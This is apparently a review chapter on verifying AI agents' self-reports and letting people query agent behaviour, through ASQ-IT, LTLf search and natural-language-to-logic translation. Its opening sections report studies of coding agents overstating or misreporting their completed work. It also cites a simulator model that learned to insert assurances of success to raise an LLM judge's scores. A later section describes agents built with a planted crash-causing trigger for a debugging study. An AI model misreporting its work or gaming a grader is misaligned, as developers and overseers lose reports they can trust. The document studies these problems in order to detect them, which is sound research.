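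Reports on finished work are easier to check, and developers who use coding agents read them every day. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with the conversations and tool records that preceded them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in public software projects. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not establish. Some of these claims may have been true by luck.

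Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. These proportions may not hold for claims nobody challenged, but they suggest that the usual problem is agents drawing unjustified conclusions from real work rather than inventing work.

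In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it had to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried the plugin with the real program, it hung. The test was genuine, but it didn't show whether the plugin would work with the real program.

*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, and counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or only partial completion. With so few reports, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 13%, but a claim of success still needs more checking than an admission of failure.

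Inaccurate self-reports may be becoming a more prominent problem as agents improve in other ways. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that such reports made up a growing share of the problems developers objected to, while the overall rate of problems fell. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share doesn't show whether inaccurate reports became more common.

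### What the reports leave out

A report can also mislead without containing a false claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of each session appeared in the agent's final message. They also used SWE-chat, so their study and Yang and colleagues' don't provide independent samples. Their measure of omission is

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

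On average, reports left out a share of 0.906 of the agent's actions, so they mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions were unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. The measure doesn't show whether a report omitted something that would change the reader's decision, which is what matters. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

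*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a typical borderline case. An agent wrote two test scripts that did different things, and truthfully reported that it had tested its work with a fake version of a database program. It didn't identify the scripts or explain what each did. A developer might not need those details, but another agent continuing the work might.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a command, but in fact reads the file and edits it twice. If its report follows the plan, all three reported steps match the plan in order, and only two match the log. Their index subtracts one share from the other:

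3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3

A positive index means the report is closer to the plan. The index was positive in 39% of sessions and tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan. The researchers conclude that reports drift towards abandoned plans.

Part of this pattern follows from how the index is defined, though. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, every sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Some reports may well describe abandoned plans, but the correlation overstates the evidence that they do.

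### Checking reports automatically

These reports need checking, but reading every log would defeat their purpose. Yang and colleagues built a checker by giving the language model GPT-6 Astra instructions based on the mistakes they had found. It compares each claim with the records from before the report. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%.

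Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker, built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 37 that a human coder rejected, and rejected only seven that the coder accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. The estimate does not confirm Yang and colleagues' similar figure of 37%, because it counts claims instead of reports and the checker was unreliable.

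### Rewarding a report for honesty alone

The main argument against self-reports is that training may reward a report for looking good. If a grader accepts a confident claim of success in an agent's final message without checking it, training will favour confident claims. Yang and colleagues cite a related case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated an agent's surroundings learned to insert assurances of success into its output. This raised its scores from a language-model judge without making the simulation more accurate. Nobody has shown that the same process caused the false reports in SWE-chat.

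One approach is to reward honesty separately from task performance. In December 2025, OpenAI described "confessions", in which a model writes a separate report that training rewards only for honesty. If one grader scores the task and the report together, an agent that has failed might get 1 for claiming success and 0 for admitting failure. With a separate honesty score, admitting failure doesn't lower the agent's task score, and the report gets full marks.

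The grader still has to find out whether the report is honest. If it can't, training will reward reports that seem honest to the grader, which brings back the original problem. Separate rewards also don't help with mistakes that the agent hasn't noticed. The agent that tested its plugin with a stand-in might have confessed to nothing because it thought the test was sufficient.

Yang and colleagues also propose scoring an agent's report separately from its task. They warn against rewarding only the absence of false claims, because an agent could then score well by reporting almost nothing. They suggest comparing three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get a high reporting score. They haven't tested whether training with such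 scores would make reports more faithful.

### Agents that train on their own rules

Another approach is to change the behaviour so that it fits the description. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, alternated between describing an agent and training it. After the agent has made some attempts at a task, a language model compares the attempts that earned the most reward with those that earned the least, and writes a rule for doing well, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH" in a maze with coloured squares. The rule then influences the next round of training.

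To give the rule this influence, a language model turns it into a probability π_L(a|s) for each action a in each situation s. When the program updates its estimates of the action values Q, it assumes that the agent's next action will be

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) + λ log π_L(a|s)]

Here λ sets how much weight the rule gets. Suppose the agent's own estimates are 0.8 for north and 0.5 for east, while the rule gives east a probability of 0.91 and north 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the totals are about 0.45 for north and 0.49 for east, so the program assumes east. With λ = 0.05, they are about 0.62 and 0.50, so it assumes north. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q, so the rule affects the agent's behaviour only by having helped shape those estimates.

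The rules did change what agents learned. In one game, a speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and can send only numbers to a listener, who has to pick the blue balls. Agents trained without rules solved the game with arbitrary codes, in which 1 might mean ball 3. Agents trained with the rules they generated settled on the code people would expect, in which 1 means ball 1, so their behaviour was easier to describe truthfully in a sentence.

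In the maze, all the final rules gave the right move for red squares, and 60% gave the right moves for blue ones. But a language model using only these rules never reached the goal within the time limit, so the rules left out most of what the agent had learned. Still, in a study with 50 students, those who received a rule solved a new maze in fewer steps than those who received a picture of the best moves in a similar maze, or no help. This shows that the rules were good advice about mazes, but not that they described the agent accurately.

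Training an agent to follow a rule makes the rule more likely to be true of the agent, but doesn't guarantee it. The language model writes the rule to explain success, so the rule may leave out the agent's bad habits. The agent also keeps learning after the rule is written, and can learn to act against it. When Srivastava and colleagues paired listeners with a speaker that used a scrambled code, listeners guided by a wrong rule learned more slowly but eventually learned the code.

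The rule therefore needs the same check as any other description. If the finished agent went south on 95 of 100 red squares in new mazes, the rule would be a good account of its behaviour on red squares, but we would still know nothing about what it does on squares with no colour.

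## Asking for demonstrations with a fixed set of terms

A reader who doubts a description of an agent's behaviour may want to see that behaviour, but clips that a program chose for other reasons may not show it. Amitai and colleagues built ASQ-IT so that people can request clips themselves. A user chooses terms from menus to describe a stretch of behaviour, and the system searches recordings of the agent for matching clips.

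Like Hayes and Shah's program, ASQ-IT takes questions built from a fixed set of predicates, but its queries can also specify the order of events, for example that the agent starts behind another car and later has no car in front of it. ASQ-IT answers with clips instead of a sentence, so the viewer has to interpret them.

### A start, an end and a constraint

In both user studies, the agent drove a green car among blue ones on a simulated highway with four lanes, numbered from the top of the screen. Before anyone asks a question, the system runs the agent in the simulator and records every frame. It doesn't need access to the agent's network or reward.

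An expert chooses the predicates and writes a test for each. The predicate "lane-1" is true if the green car's vertical position is within a certain range, and "behind" is true if a blue car is ahead of it in the same lane. The system runs these tests on every frame and stores the predicates that are true, such as {lane-1, behind}. Predicates can also describe actions. Amitai and colleagues made a version for Frogger with a predicate for each of the frog's four moves, so a person can ask for clips in which the frog never moves down.

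On the highway, menus let the user choose a lane and a position relative to other cars for the first frame and for the last. In another menu, the user can require a feature to stay constant, change, or change into another feature between those frames. Anything left blank is unrestricted. There are 5 positions and 5 lanes for the start, 6 positions and 5 lanes for the end, and 40 constraints, which makes 30,000 possible queries. Amitai and colleagues settled on menus after pilot participants wrote free-text requests that were too ambiguous for the system.

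If we want to see the agent overtake, we could ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind a car and end in lane 4, with "behind" changing along the way. Some of the clips might show overtaking, but in others the other car might have moved out of the way, because "behind" records only whether there is a car in front. We would have to watch the clips to tell which happened.

### Next, eventually, always and until

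ASQ-IT translates each query into a formula of linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. Engineers use linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify how a system must behave over time and then to prove that it does. LTL describes runs that never end, and LTLf adapts it to finite recordings. ASQ-IT uses the formula as a search term, and a clip matches if the formula is true at the clip's first frame.

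LTLf adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not". If φ and ψ are any two statements, then at a given frame:

- Xφ ("next φ") is true if there is another frame after this one and φ is true there.
- Fφ ("eventually φ") is true if φ is true now or at some later frame.
- Gφ ("always φ") is true if φ is true now and at every later frame.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true now or at some later frame, and φ is true at every frame before that.

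Amitai and colleagues illustrate these with two clips of three frames each.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | lane 1 | lane 1 | another lane |
| Clip B | lane 1 | lane 1 | lane 1, behind a car |

The formula "F behind" matches clip B, where the agent ends up behind a car, but not clip A, where it never does. "G lane-1" also matches only clip B, because the agent leaves lane 1 in the last frame of clip A. (Amitai and colleagues' text mistakenly swaps the two clips for this formula.) "lane-1 U behind" matches clip B, because the agent is in lane 1 in both frames before it is behind a car. It doesn't match clip A, because "until" requires the second event to happen. "X lane-1" matches both clips, because it requires only that the agent be in lane 1 in the second frame.

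We can separate "always" from "until" by changing the last frame of clip B so that the agent is in lane 2, behind a car. "lane-1 U behind" still matches, because the agent was in lane 1 until then, but "G lane-1" no longer does. If we also put the agent in lane 2 in the second frame, only "F behind" and similar weaker formulas match.

Our overtaking query becomes

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4

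The first two terms describe the first frame. "F ¬behind" means that at some point there is no car in front. "FG lane-4" means that from some frame onwards the agent stays in lane 4, which in a clip that ends is the same as being in lane 4 in the last frame. If we instead want the agent to stay behind a car all the way across, the formula is

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

The search can handle any LTLf formula, including many that the menus can't produce. An earlier interface let people add an intermediate state, so they could ask for a zigzag from lane 1 to lane 4 and back, written as lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1).

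### Finding the end of a match, then the start

A recording of 10,000 frames contains about 50 million possible clips, since a clip can start at any frame and end at any later one. The system uses automata to avoid testing them all. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of internal states. It reads one frame at a time, moves to a new state depending on which predicates are true, and accepts if it reaches one of certain states. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the clips that match it.

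Suppose the query is for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, and part of a recording looks like this:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first automaton reads forward and accepts as soon as the frames so far end with a match. It only has to track whether lane 1 has appeared yet. Lane 1 appears at frame 2 and lane 4 at frame 6, so the automaton accepts at frame 6. This gives the system the end of the match but not its start.

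To find the beginning, the system reverses the automaton for the query itself, so that it starts from the accepting states and follows every transition backwards. The reversed automaton reads frames 6, 5, 4 and 3, and accepts at frame 3, the first frame in lane 1 that it reaches. The clip is therefore frames 3 to 6. Frame 2 would also have been a valid start, but the backward search stops at the nearest one. The system then looks for the next match from frame 7 onwards.

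The system reads each frame at most once in each direction, so a recording twice as long takes about twice as long to search. Building the automaton can be much slower than searching, because in the worst case the number of states grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula, but the menus keep formulas short. On average over ten queries of varying complexity, building the automaton took 1.16 seconds, searching took 0.19 seconds and making the videos took 0.39 seconds.

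In the first version of ASQ-IT, Amitai and colleagues joined many runs end to end, so a match could in principle begin in one run and end in the next. The later version searches each run separately and discards clips that are too short or too long. A long clip may meet the conditions for the first and last frames but include a lot of unrelated driving. Discarding these clips makes the results easier to watch, but it also excludes any behaviour that takes longer than the limit.

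### Whether laypeople understood the queries

Amitai and colleagues tested the menus on 40 people recruited online, and excluded two who had finished unusually quickly. Participants had about ten minutes of training, with quizzes they had to pass to continue, and then tried the system. They answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. In two, they picked the query that could have produced a given video. In another two, they picked the query that matched a description in words, and in the last two, they picked the description that matched a query.

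On four of the six questions, about 90% of participants answered correctly, and accuracy on all six was significantly higher than the 25% expected from guessing. Two confusions accounted for roughly 90% of the errors. Some people mixed up "behind" and "in front of", apparently unsure whether the term described the agent or the other car. Others misunderstood the constraint and mostly ignored it, which is a problem when queries differ only in their constraint.

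Amitai and colleagues conclude that laypeople can both understand and formulate queries. But the questions asked participants to choose among four finished queries, which is easier than composing one. Participants could also use the system during the test. It couldn't give them the answer directly, but a participant who had to match a query to a video could have entered each of the four queries and compared the results.

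People who misunderstand the menus may not find out. Someone who reverses "behind" and "in front of" will see the cars in the wrong order in the clips. But if they misread "stays constant", the system will still return clips with the right start and end, which will not look wrong.

Participants rated the system as effective but were neutral about how efficient it was to use. Several wanted a simpler interface or fewer options, while others described behaviour they wanted to see but couldn't specify.

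### Looking for a planted fault

A second study tested whether queries help people work out what triggers an agent's faulty behaviour. Amitai and colleagues built faulty agents by joining two policies. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, and the second then took over and tried to crash into other cars. In the main task, the trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen.

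Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning took part in individual interviews of about 45 minutes, thinking aloud as they worked. Eight used ASQ-IT, which showed up to four randomly chosen matches for each query and more on request. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which gave them 40 clips in order of importance.

Participants first practised on a different faulty agent, with four possible triggers to choose from. All eight ASQ-IT users found the right trigger by querying the options, and for six of them it was obvious as soon as they queried it. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to watch clips without knowing which options would appear, and mostly chose the option they had seen most often.

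For the main task, everyone watched two clips of the agent going wrong, suggested possible triggers, and then used their system to test their suggestions. The exact trigger scored 3, a partly correct answer 1 and an unrelated one 0. People could list several triggers in their first answer, which scored 2 if the right one was among them, but their final answer had to be a single trigger.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
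|---|---|---|
| Had the right trigger among their first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Mean score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |
| Revised their hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Gave the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |

Of the six ASQ-IT users who revised their hypotheses, four improved their score and two kept the same one. One of them first thought the agent went wrong when it fell behind faster cars and tried to catch up. After nine queries and 72 clips, this person found the exact trigger.

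In the HIGHLIGHTS group, three people who had suggested the right trigger gave it up for a vaguer answer. They had wanted clips that would confirm or refute it, but the system couldn't provide them. HIGHLIGHTS tended to choose moments close to a crash, which didn't always include the trigger. One participant complained that even a hundred more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they needed something that could prove them wrong.

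The groups are too small to establish that ASQ-IT leads to better answers. Four of the eight people in the ASQ-IT group gave exact answers, compared with one of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group, but if the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in ASQ-IT's favour would still occur about 32% of the time. The changes in score look more convincing, because randomly reshuffling the 13 changes between the groups produces a difference this large only about 5% of the time. But the HIGHLIGHTS group started with higher scores, which left it more room to fall and less room to improve than the ASQ-IT group. The interviews do establish that some people can use queries to test an idea and abandon it when it is wrong.

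The task also suited ASQ-IT. "Lane 2" and "above" were both in its menus, so anyone who thought of the right trigger could enter it exactly. If the agent had instead gone wrong above a certain speed, no query could have isolated the trigger, and ASQ-IT users would have had to notice the pattern in clips they had requested for other reasons. The paper's first author also conducted all the interviews, including those about the competing system. Amitai and colleagues argue that his presence affected both groups equally, but participants may have been more willing to praise the system he had built.

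### Requests that the menus can't express

Participants in the two studies wanted to ask for many things. Amitai and colleagues describe the laypeople's requests as either complex or impossible to represent in LTLf, but the logic often isn't the obstacle.

| Request | What would make it possible |
|---|---|
| "Not in lane 2", several constraints at once, or an intermediate state | More menu options, since LTLf can already express these |
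| The agent's speed, or its distance from other cars | New predicates, which an expert has to write |
| Obstacles, merging lanes or emergency vehicles | Recordings that include them |

The recorded states contain the speeds and positions of the green car and its nearest neighbours, so an expert could easily write a predicate for "faster than 100 km/h". But a search for an emergency vehicle will fail if no recording includes one.

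Adding terms would make the menus harder to use. If users could also choose one of three speed ranges, or any speed, separately for the start and the end, the number of possible queries would rise from 30,000 to 30,000 × 4 × 4 = 480,000. The interface for Frogger already allows about 11 billion queries.

The choice of predicates also affects what people can discover. Amitai and colleagues based the highway predicates on what pilot participants often asked about, mainly the agent's lane and its position relative to other cars. This suits common questions, but an agent's most serious fault may depend on something nobody thought to ask about. Someone adapting ASQ-IT to another agent would have to choose new predicates. Both user studies used the highway environment, and Frogger appeared only in pilots, so the studies don't show how well the approach works elsewhere.

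### Letting the system, the person or both choose

In HIGHLIGHTS the designer chooses the clips, and in ASQ-IT the viewer does. Viewers can therefore follow up their own doubts, but they are unlikely to ask about behaviour they have never imagined, such as a robot driving backwards through a room.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, compared both approaches with a mixture of the two. In their system, AI Teacher, an example is a situation and the action the robot takes in it. People can set up a situation on the screen, for instance by moving the robot or removing a fire, and ask what the robot would do. The system gets the answer from the policy instead of searching recordings, so the situation can be one that has never occurred.

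The system can also choose examples itself. To do this, it keeps a list of hypotheses that the person might hold about the robot and estimates how strongly they believe each one. After an example in which the robot takes action a in situation s, the belief b(e) in hypothesis e becomes

b′(e) ∝ πₑ(a|s) × b(e)

Here πₑ(a|s) is the probability of that action if the hypothesis is true, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a rescue robot does the nearest task first or always puts out fires first. The system shows a scene with debris close by and a fire further away, and the robot heads for the fire. If this move has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, the person's belief in "fires first" should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If the fire had been the nearest task, the person would have learned nothing from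 the example, because both hypotheses predict the same move. The system looks for a sequence of examples that should let the person predict the robot's action in as many situations as possible.

In the study, 24 people learned the behaviour of three simulated robots from 25 examples each. A program chose the examples for one robot, the participants chose them for another, and for the third the participants decided the proportions of a mixture of the two. Afterwards, they predicted the robot's actions in 20 new situations.

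For a robot that sorted recycling, people who learned from the mixture got 90% right, compared with 68% for those who learned from the program's examples alone. Only eight people used each method with this robot. Across all three robots, the method made no significant difference to how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or identified the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). The mixture also did no better than letting people choose every example. The program-only examples came from a different algorithm, by Huang and colleagues, so any advantage of the mixture over them may be partly due to better automatic choices.

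In a survey after the study, 92% of participants rated the examples they could design as important to their learning, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and control over the balance between them.

Many participants had the most difficulty with a robot that moved around a room, although it had only 400 possible situations, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Qian and Unhelkar suggest this was because it behaved in ways people didn't expect, such as moving backwards. Automatic examples ought to help most with this kind of behaviour, but the study was too small to tell whether they did.

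### Asking with objects instead of menus

People can ask about an object that has no predicate by putting it in front of a real robot. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) had 24 people learn how a robot arm on wheels sorted blocks. The robot picked up tall blocks before small ones, and red before green within each size. One group asked for examples in a simulation, where they could arrange only the expected kinds of block. The other group could also arrange objects on a real table and watch the real robot respond.

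Some people in the second group asked questions that the simulation had no terms for. One put green markers and a green packet of chewing gum on the table to see whether the robot would pick up anything green, and another put down a shoe.

With ordinary blocks, the simulation group predicted what the robot would do correctly 97% of the time, and the other group 100%. In situations outside the robot's training, such as unfamiliar objects or changed lighting, the scores were 75% and 81%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people in the simulation group may have guessed correctly that the robot would ignore objects it didn't know.

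The real robot was also slow. People who had access to both asked for about 54 examples in simulation, at roughly 6 seconds each, and 10 on the real robot, at roughly 48 seconds each. They therefore had more examples and much more time than the simulation group, which may partly explain even the small difference in scores.

### A system that asks questions first

A system can try to find out what people have misunderstood, instead of relying on them to know what to ask. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar developed a program that quizzes people about what the robot will do, then chooses examples based on their answers. It assumes that each person's answers follow one of a list of possible policies, and picks the questions that best reveal which one. With the rescue robot, it might show nearby debris and a distant fire and ask which the robot will deal with first. A person who answers "debris"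 probably thinks the robot does the nearest task first, so the program can show an example in which the robot doesn't.

The program also accounts for the chance that a person won't understand an example. Suppose a clear example would raise someone's belief in the right policy from 0.5 to 0.9, but there is only a 50% chance that they understand it. The program calculates an expected belief of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. After each quiz, it replaces the 50% with the share of questions the person has answered correctly so far.

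In a preliminary study, 33 people read a description of what each robot was trying to do and then answered 12 questions about its actions. They got about nine right for the rescue robot but only six for a robot that had to reach a door. According to its description, the second robot would go to the closest door but avoid door 4, which doesn't tell people which moves it would make on the way. Some of these online participants also may not have read the description carefully. In the rescue task, the program used people's answers to identify the described policy for 12 of them and chose a nearly identical policy for another seven. In the door task, it identified the described policy for two people and chose a nearly identical one for another twelve. Some of the remaining cases may not be errors by the program, since people who misunderstood the description did believe something else.

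In the main study, 30 people learned how a robot behaved, heard that a software update might have changed it, and then saw six examples of the new behaviour. Fifteen saw examples chosen to suit their quiz answers, and the other fifteen saw examples chosen without regard to those answers. The first group scored higher for both robots, both at predicting actions and at ranking the robot's objectives. Everyone took the quizzes, so practice can't explain the difference, though it might in Lee and colleagues' study of clips aimed at people's mistakes. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only fifteen people.

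Amitai and colleagues propose a simpler combination, in which people watch HIGHLIGHTS clips to get a general idea of the agent and then use ASQ-IT to investigate particular behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this. In their study, more HIGHLIGHTS users included the right trigger among their initial suggestions, while ASQ-IT users were better at checking theirs. We would expect this if the two systems complement each other, but with 13 people it could easily be chance.

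## Asking for demonstrations in ordinary language

ASQ-IT's users can ask only for behaviour that its menus have terms for. Typing "show me a time you took a risk" would be easier, but it is an open question whether the system would return the right clips. The clips would have to show what the person meant by a risk, and the search would have to find most of the moments that fit. If there were none, the system would have to report that instead of returning the closest match.

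No published study appears to have tested this with people asking about a reinforcement-learning agent. In May 2026, Admoni and colleagues still listed natural-language questions about a policy as future work. But parts of such a system exist, and researchers have measured how well several of them work.

### What people wrote when they could write anything

In a pilot for ASQ-IT, Amitai and colleagues asked participants to describe in free text which kinds of behaviour they would consider problematic, which positive, and which they would be curious to see. The answers showed what interested people, but they varied greatly in detail, and many were too ambiguous for a formal system to use. Amitai and colleagues give five examples from Frogger.

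| Request | What a search program would still have to decide |
|---|---|
| "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" | How long the frog has to wait, and whether moving sideways counts as waiting |
| "The Frog maneuvers his way through the road" | Where the clip starts and ends, and which crossings don't count |
| "The Frog gets across the obstacle the fastest" | Which obstacle, and fastest out of what |
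| "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" | Whether one hop is enough, and whether the frog was avoiding the vehicle |
| "The Frog can jump longer" | Longer than what |

In the next version, participants filled in text boxes for the start and end of the clip and, optionally, for states in between or forbidden actions. For example, a request for the frog to cross the river without turning back became a start before the river, an end beyond it, and a ban on moving down. Requests in this form were better defined. Menus then replaced the text boxes, which ruled out typing mistakes and reduced effort.

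The boxes worked because they made people settle details that they could have left out of a sentence, not because the program had become better at understanding English.

### Why a clear sentence can be an unclear query

Another person would understand most of these requests well enough, but a program needs a test that every clip either passes or fails, and ordinary words often don't supply one.

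Some phrases, such as "takes time", describe a matter of degree. An LTLf formula for this phrase could require the frog to stay still for three frames or for thirty. "Fastest" compares crossings, so no formula can identify the fastest one from a single clip. The program would have to find every crossing and sort them by length.

A request may also leave out where the behaviour begins or ends. A clip of the frog manoeuvring through traffic could start when it steps onto the road, or several seconds earlier while it waits for a gap. The earlier start might explain the crossing much better, but the request doesn't specify it.

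Other requests use words that nobody has written a predicate for. In ASQ-IT's later study of faulty driving agents, some participants had hypotheses about the agent's speed or its regret about an action, but the menus had no term for either. A programmer could define regret as changing lanes and changing back within three seconds, but that definition would also match a car that quickly overtakes another and returns to its lane.

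Value words such as "risky" are harder still, because people disagree about what they mean. A nervous passenger may call any fast driving risky, while an engineer may use the word only for driving that leaves too little time to brake. Amitai and colleagues hope that a future query language will handle such words.

The importance measure in HIGHLIGHTS would be a poor test for risk because it does not depend on which action the agent took. An agent that walks past lava would get the same score as one that steps into it.

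Finally, some requests are about what an agent can do, but recordings show only what it has done. One participant in the debugging study had been looking at clips that started in lane 3, then asked for clips that also ended in lane 1, to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash. The researcher had to explain that the system returns only clips that satisfy the query. A car that crashed on the way would never end in lane 1, so the results would not include the crash.

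If such a search finds nothing, the agent may be unable to make the move, or it may never have had a reason to. To find out which is true, someone has to put the agent in the situation and run it, as people could do with Qian and Unhelkar's AI Teacher.

### One request, from sentence to clips

Suppose someone studying the highway agent writes, "Show me a time you took a risk while changing lanes." The system has to interpret the request, connect its words to tests, confirm the result with the person, and then search.

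To interpret it, the system has to choose a meaning for "risk". Three are plausible here: the agent moved in front of a car that was about to catch up with it, it changed lanes at high speed, or it changed lanes when it had no need to. Suppose the recordings contain these three lane changes:

| Lane change | Time until the car behind would reach the agent | Agent's speed | Was a slower car in the way? |
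|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 seconds | 90 km/h | Yes |
| B | 4.0 seconds | 130 km/h | Yes |
| C | 3.5 seconds | 95 km/h | No |

The first meaning picks out A, the second B and the third C. Each clip would look like a sensible answer to someone who didn't know about the other two, so they might never notice that the system had chosen a different meaning from theirs.

Grounding ties the chosen meaning to a test that a computer can run. The recorded states include the positions and speeds of the nearest cars, so a program can calculate how soon the car behind would arrive. In A, that car is 20 metres back and closing at 12 metres per second, which gives 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.7 seconds. A programmer could define the predicate "tight" as less than two seconds, and "changing" as being partway between lanes. The query is then

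F(changing ∧ tight)

This formula matches a clip if at some point the agent is changing lanes and the gap is tight.

To confirm the query, the system has to turn it back into words. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built this step into a system that designs controllers for machines. A language model translates the user's requirement into LTL, fixed rules translate the formula back into English, and the user approves or rejects the result. A language model also explains the English version, but the user's approval applies only to the rules' wording. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that had misread the request might repeat the misreading when explaining the formula.

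However, a user can approve a sentence without knowing how the system defines its words. If the programmer had named the predicate "risky" instead of "tight", the system would ask whether the user wanted clips in which the agent changes lanes and is risky, and anyone would agree to that. The system should instead state the test behind the predicate, which is whether "a car in the new lane would reach the agent in less than two seconds".

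Even then, most people don't know what a two-second gap looks like on the screen. The system could show them one lane change with a gap of 1.8 seconds and another with 2.2, and ask whether the cutoff should fall between them.

ASQ-IT could already carry out the last step, because its search accepts any LTLf formula. If nothing matched, the system would have to report that no lane change had a gap under two seconds. If it raised the limit to three seconds without telling the person, it would find clips, but the person would wrongly conclude that the agent had taken the risk they asked about.

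### Translating English into logic

Researchers have worked on the translation step for years, mostly so that engineers can state requirements for robots and software in English. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into parts and tests each one. It illustrates the parts with NL2TL, a system that translates the sentence "You have an apple until you eat it" in two stages. A language model first replaces the phrases that name conditions with placeholders, giving "prop1 until prop2". A smaller network trained for the purpose then turns this into the formula prop1 U prop2.

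A third part, grounding, has to connect prop1 and prop2 to conditions in a particular world. This can require everyday knowledge. In one of English and colleagues' test worlds, a warehouse, a sentence might mention a "glass for alcoholic beverage", which the system has to match to the item listed as wine_glass. The table shows the best result for each part.

| | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
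|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (average overlap with the right ones) | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| Translating the logic, given the right phrases | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every phrase in the sentence correctly | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Whole task | 54% | 60% | 46% |

The systems had little trouble with the logic but failed at grounding. The last row probably overstates their accuracy. For traffic lights and the warehouse, it is higher than the row above, which should be impossible if it counted only formulas with every phrase grounded correctly. The figures are almost identical to those from another test, in which a formula had to accept one recording that fitted the sentence and reject one that didn't. A formula with a wrong term can pass that test by luck.

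These grounding results come from older and smaller models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, and current ones would probably do better. The highway agent would also need only a few dozen predicates, and a language model could read them all before answering. But if no existing predicate captures "risky", even a perfect model can only offer a substitute.

Bayat and colleagues tested newer models, but only on the logic, with placeholders instead of real conditions. Given instructions but no examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula with the right meaning 68% of the time, and GPT-5.5 63%. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised these figures to 69% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex.

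Most people's requests would be much simpler than these test sentences. A program had generated the formulas at random, some with as many as nine nested time operators, and other language models had rephrased the English versions. Faulty English also caused some of the failures. The researchers checked by hand the sentences that every model had failed, and rewrote 29% of the rephrased sentences. This raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Since they checked only sentences with no correct answers, the correction could hardly have lowered any model's score.

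Current models make fewer mistakes on requirements that engineers might really write. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models given only a few examples got perfect or nearly perfect results on most of its test requirements. The remaining mistakes kept recurring. For one requirement, the models often swapped "if" and "then". Under another, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen, but the models' formulas often covered the talking or the listening and not both. People's difficulty ratings didn't reliably predict which requirements the models would get wrong.

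A translator still has trouble even when it is given the conditions for a particular field. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a system on more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and gave it a definition of each condition. Its formulas had the right meaning 28% of the time.

Quansah and Bonnah's system also checks that each formula can be true and can be false, and 86% of its formulas passed. At least 58% of the formulas therefore passed this check and were still wrong. Someone whose search produced one of these formulas would get clips that answered a different question, with no error message.

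*LTLGuard* (2026) improves smaller models without further training. It restricts a model's output to valid formulas and gives it examples that resemble the request, which helped every model tested. It uses a test set from nl2spec, an earlier system in which the user can correct the translation. For clip search, these corrections may matter more than a few points of accuracy, because only the user knows what they meant.

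### A requirement is not a search query

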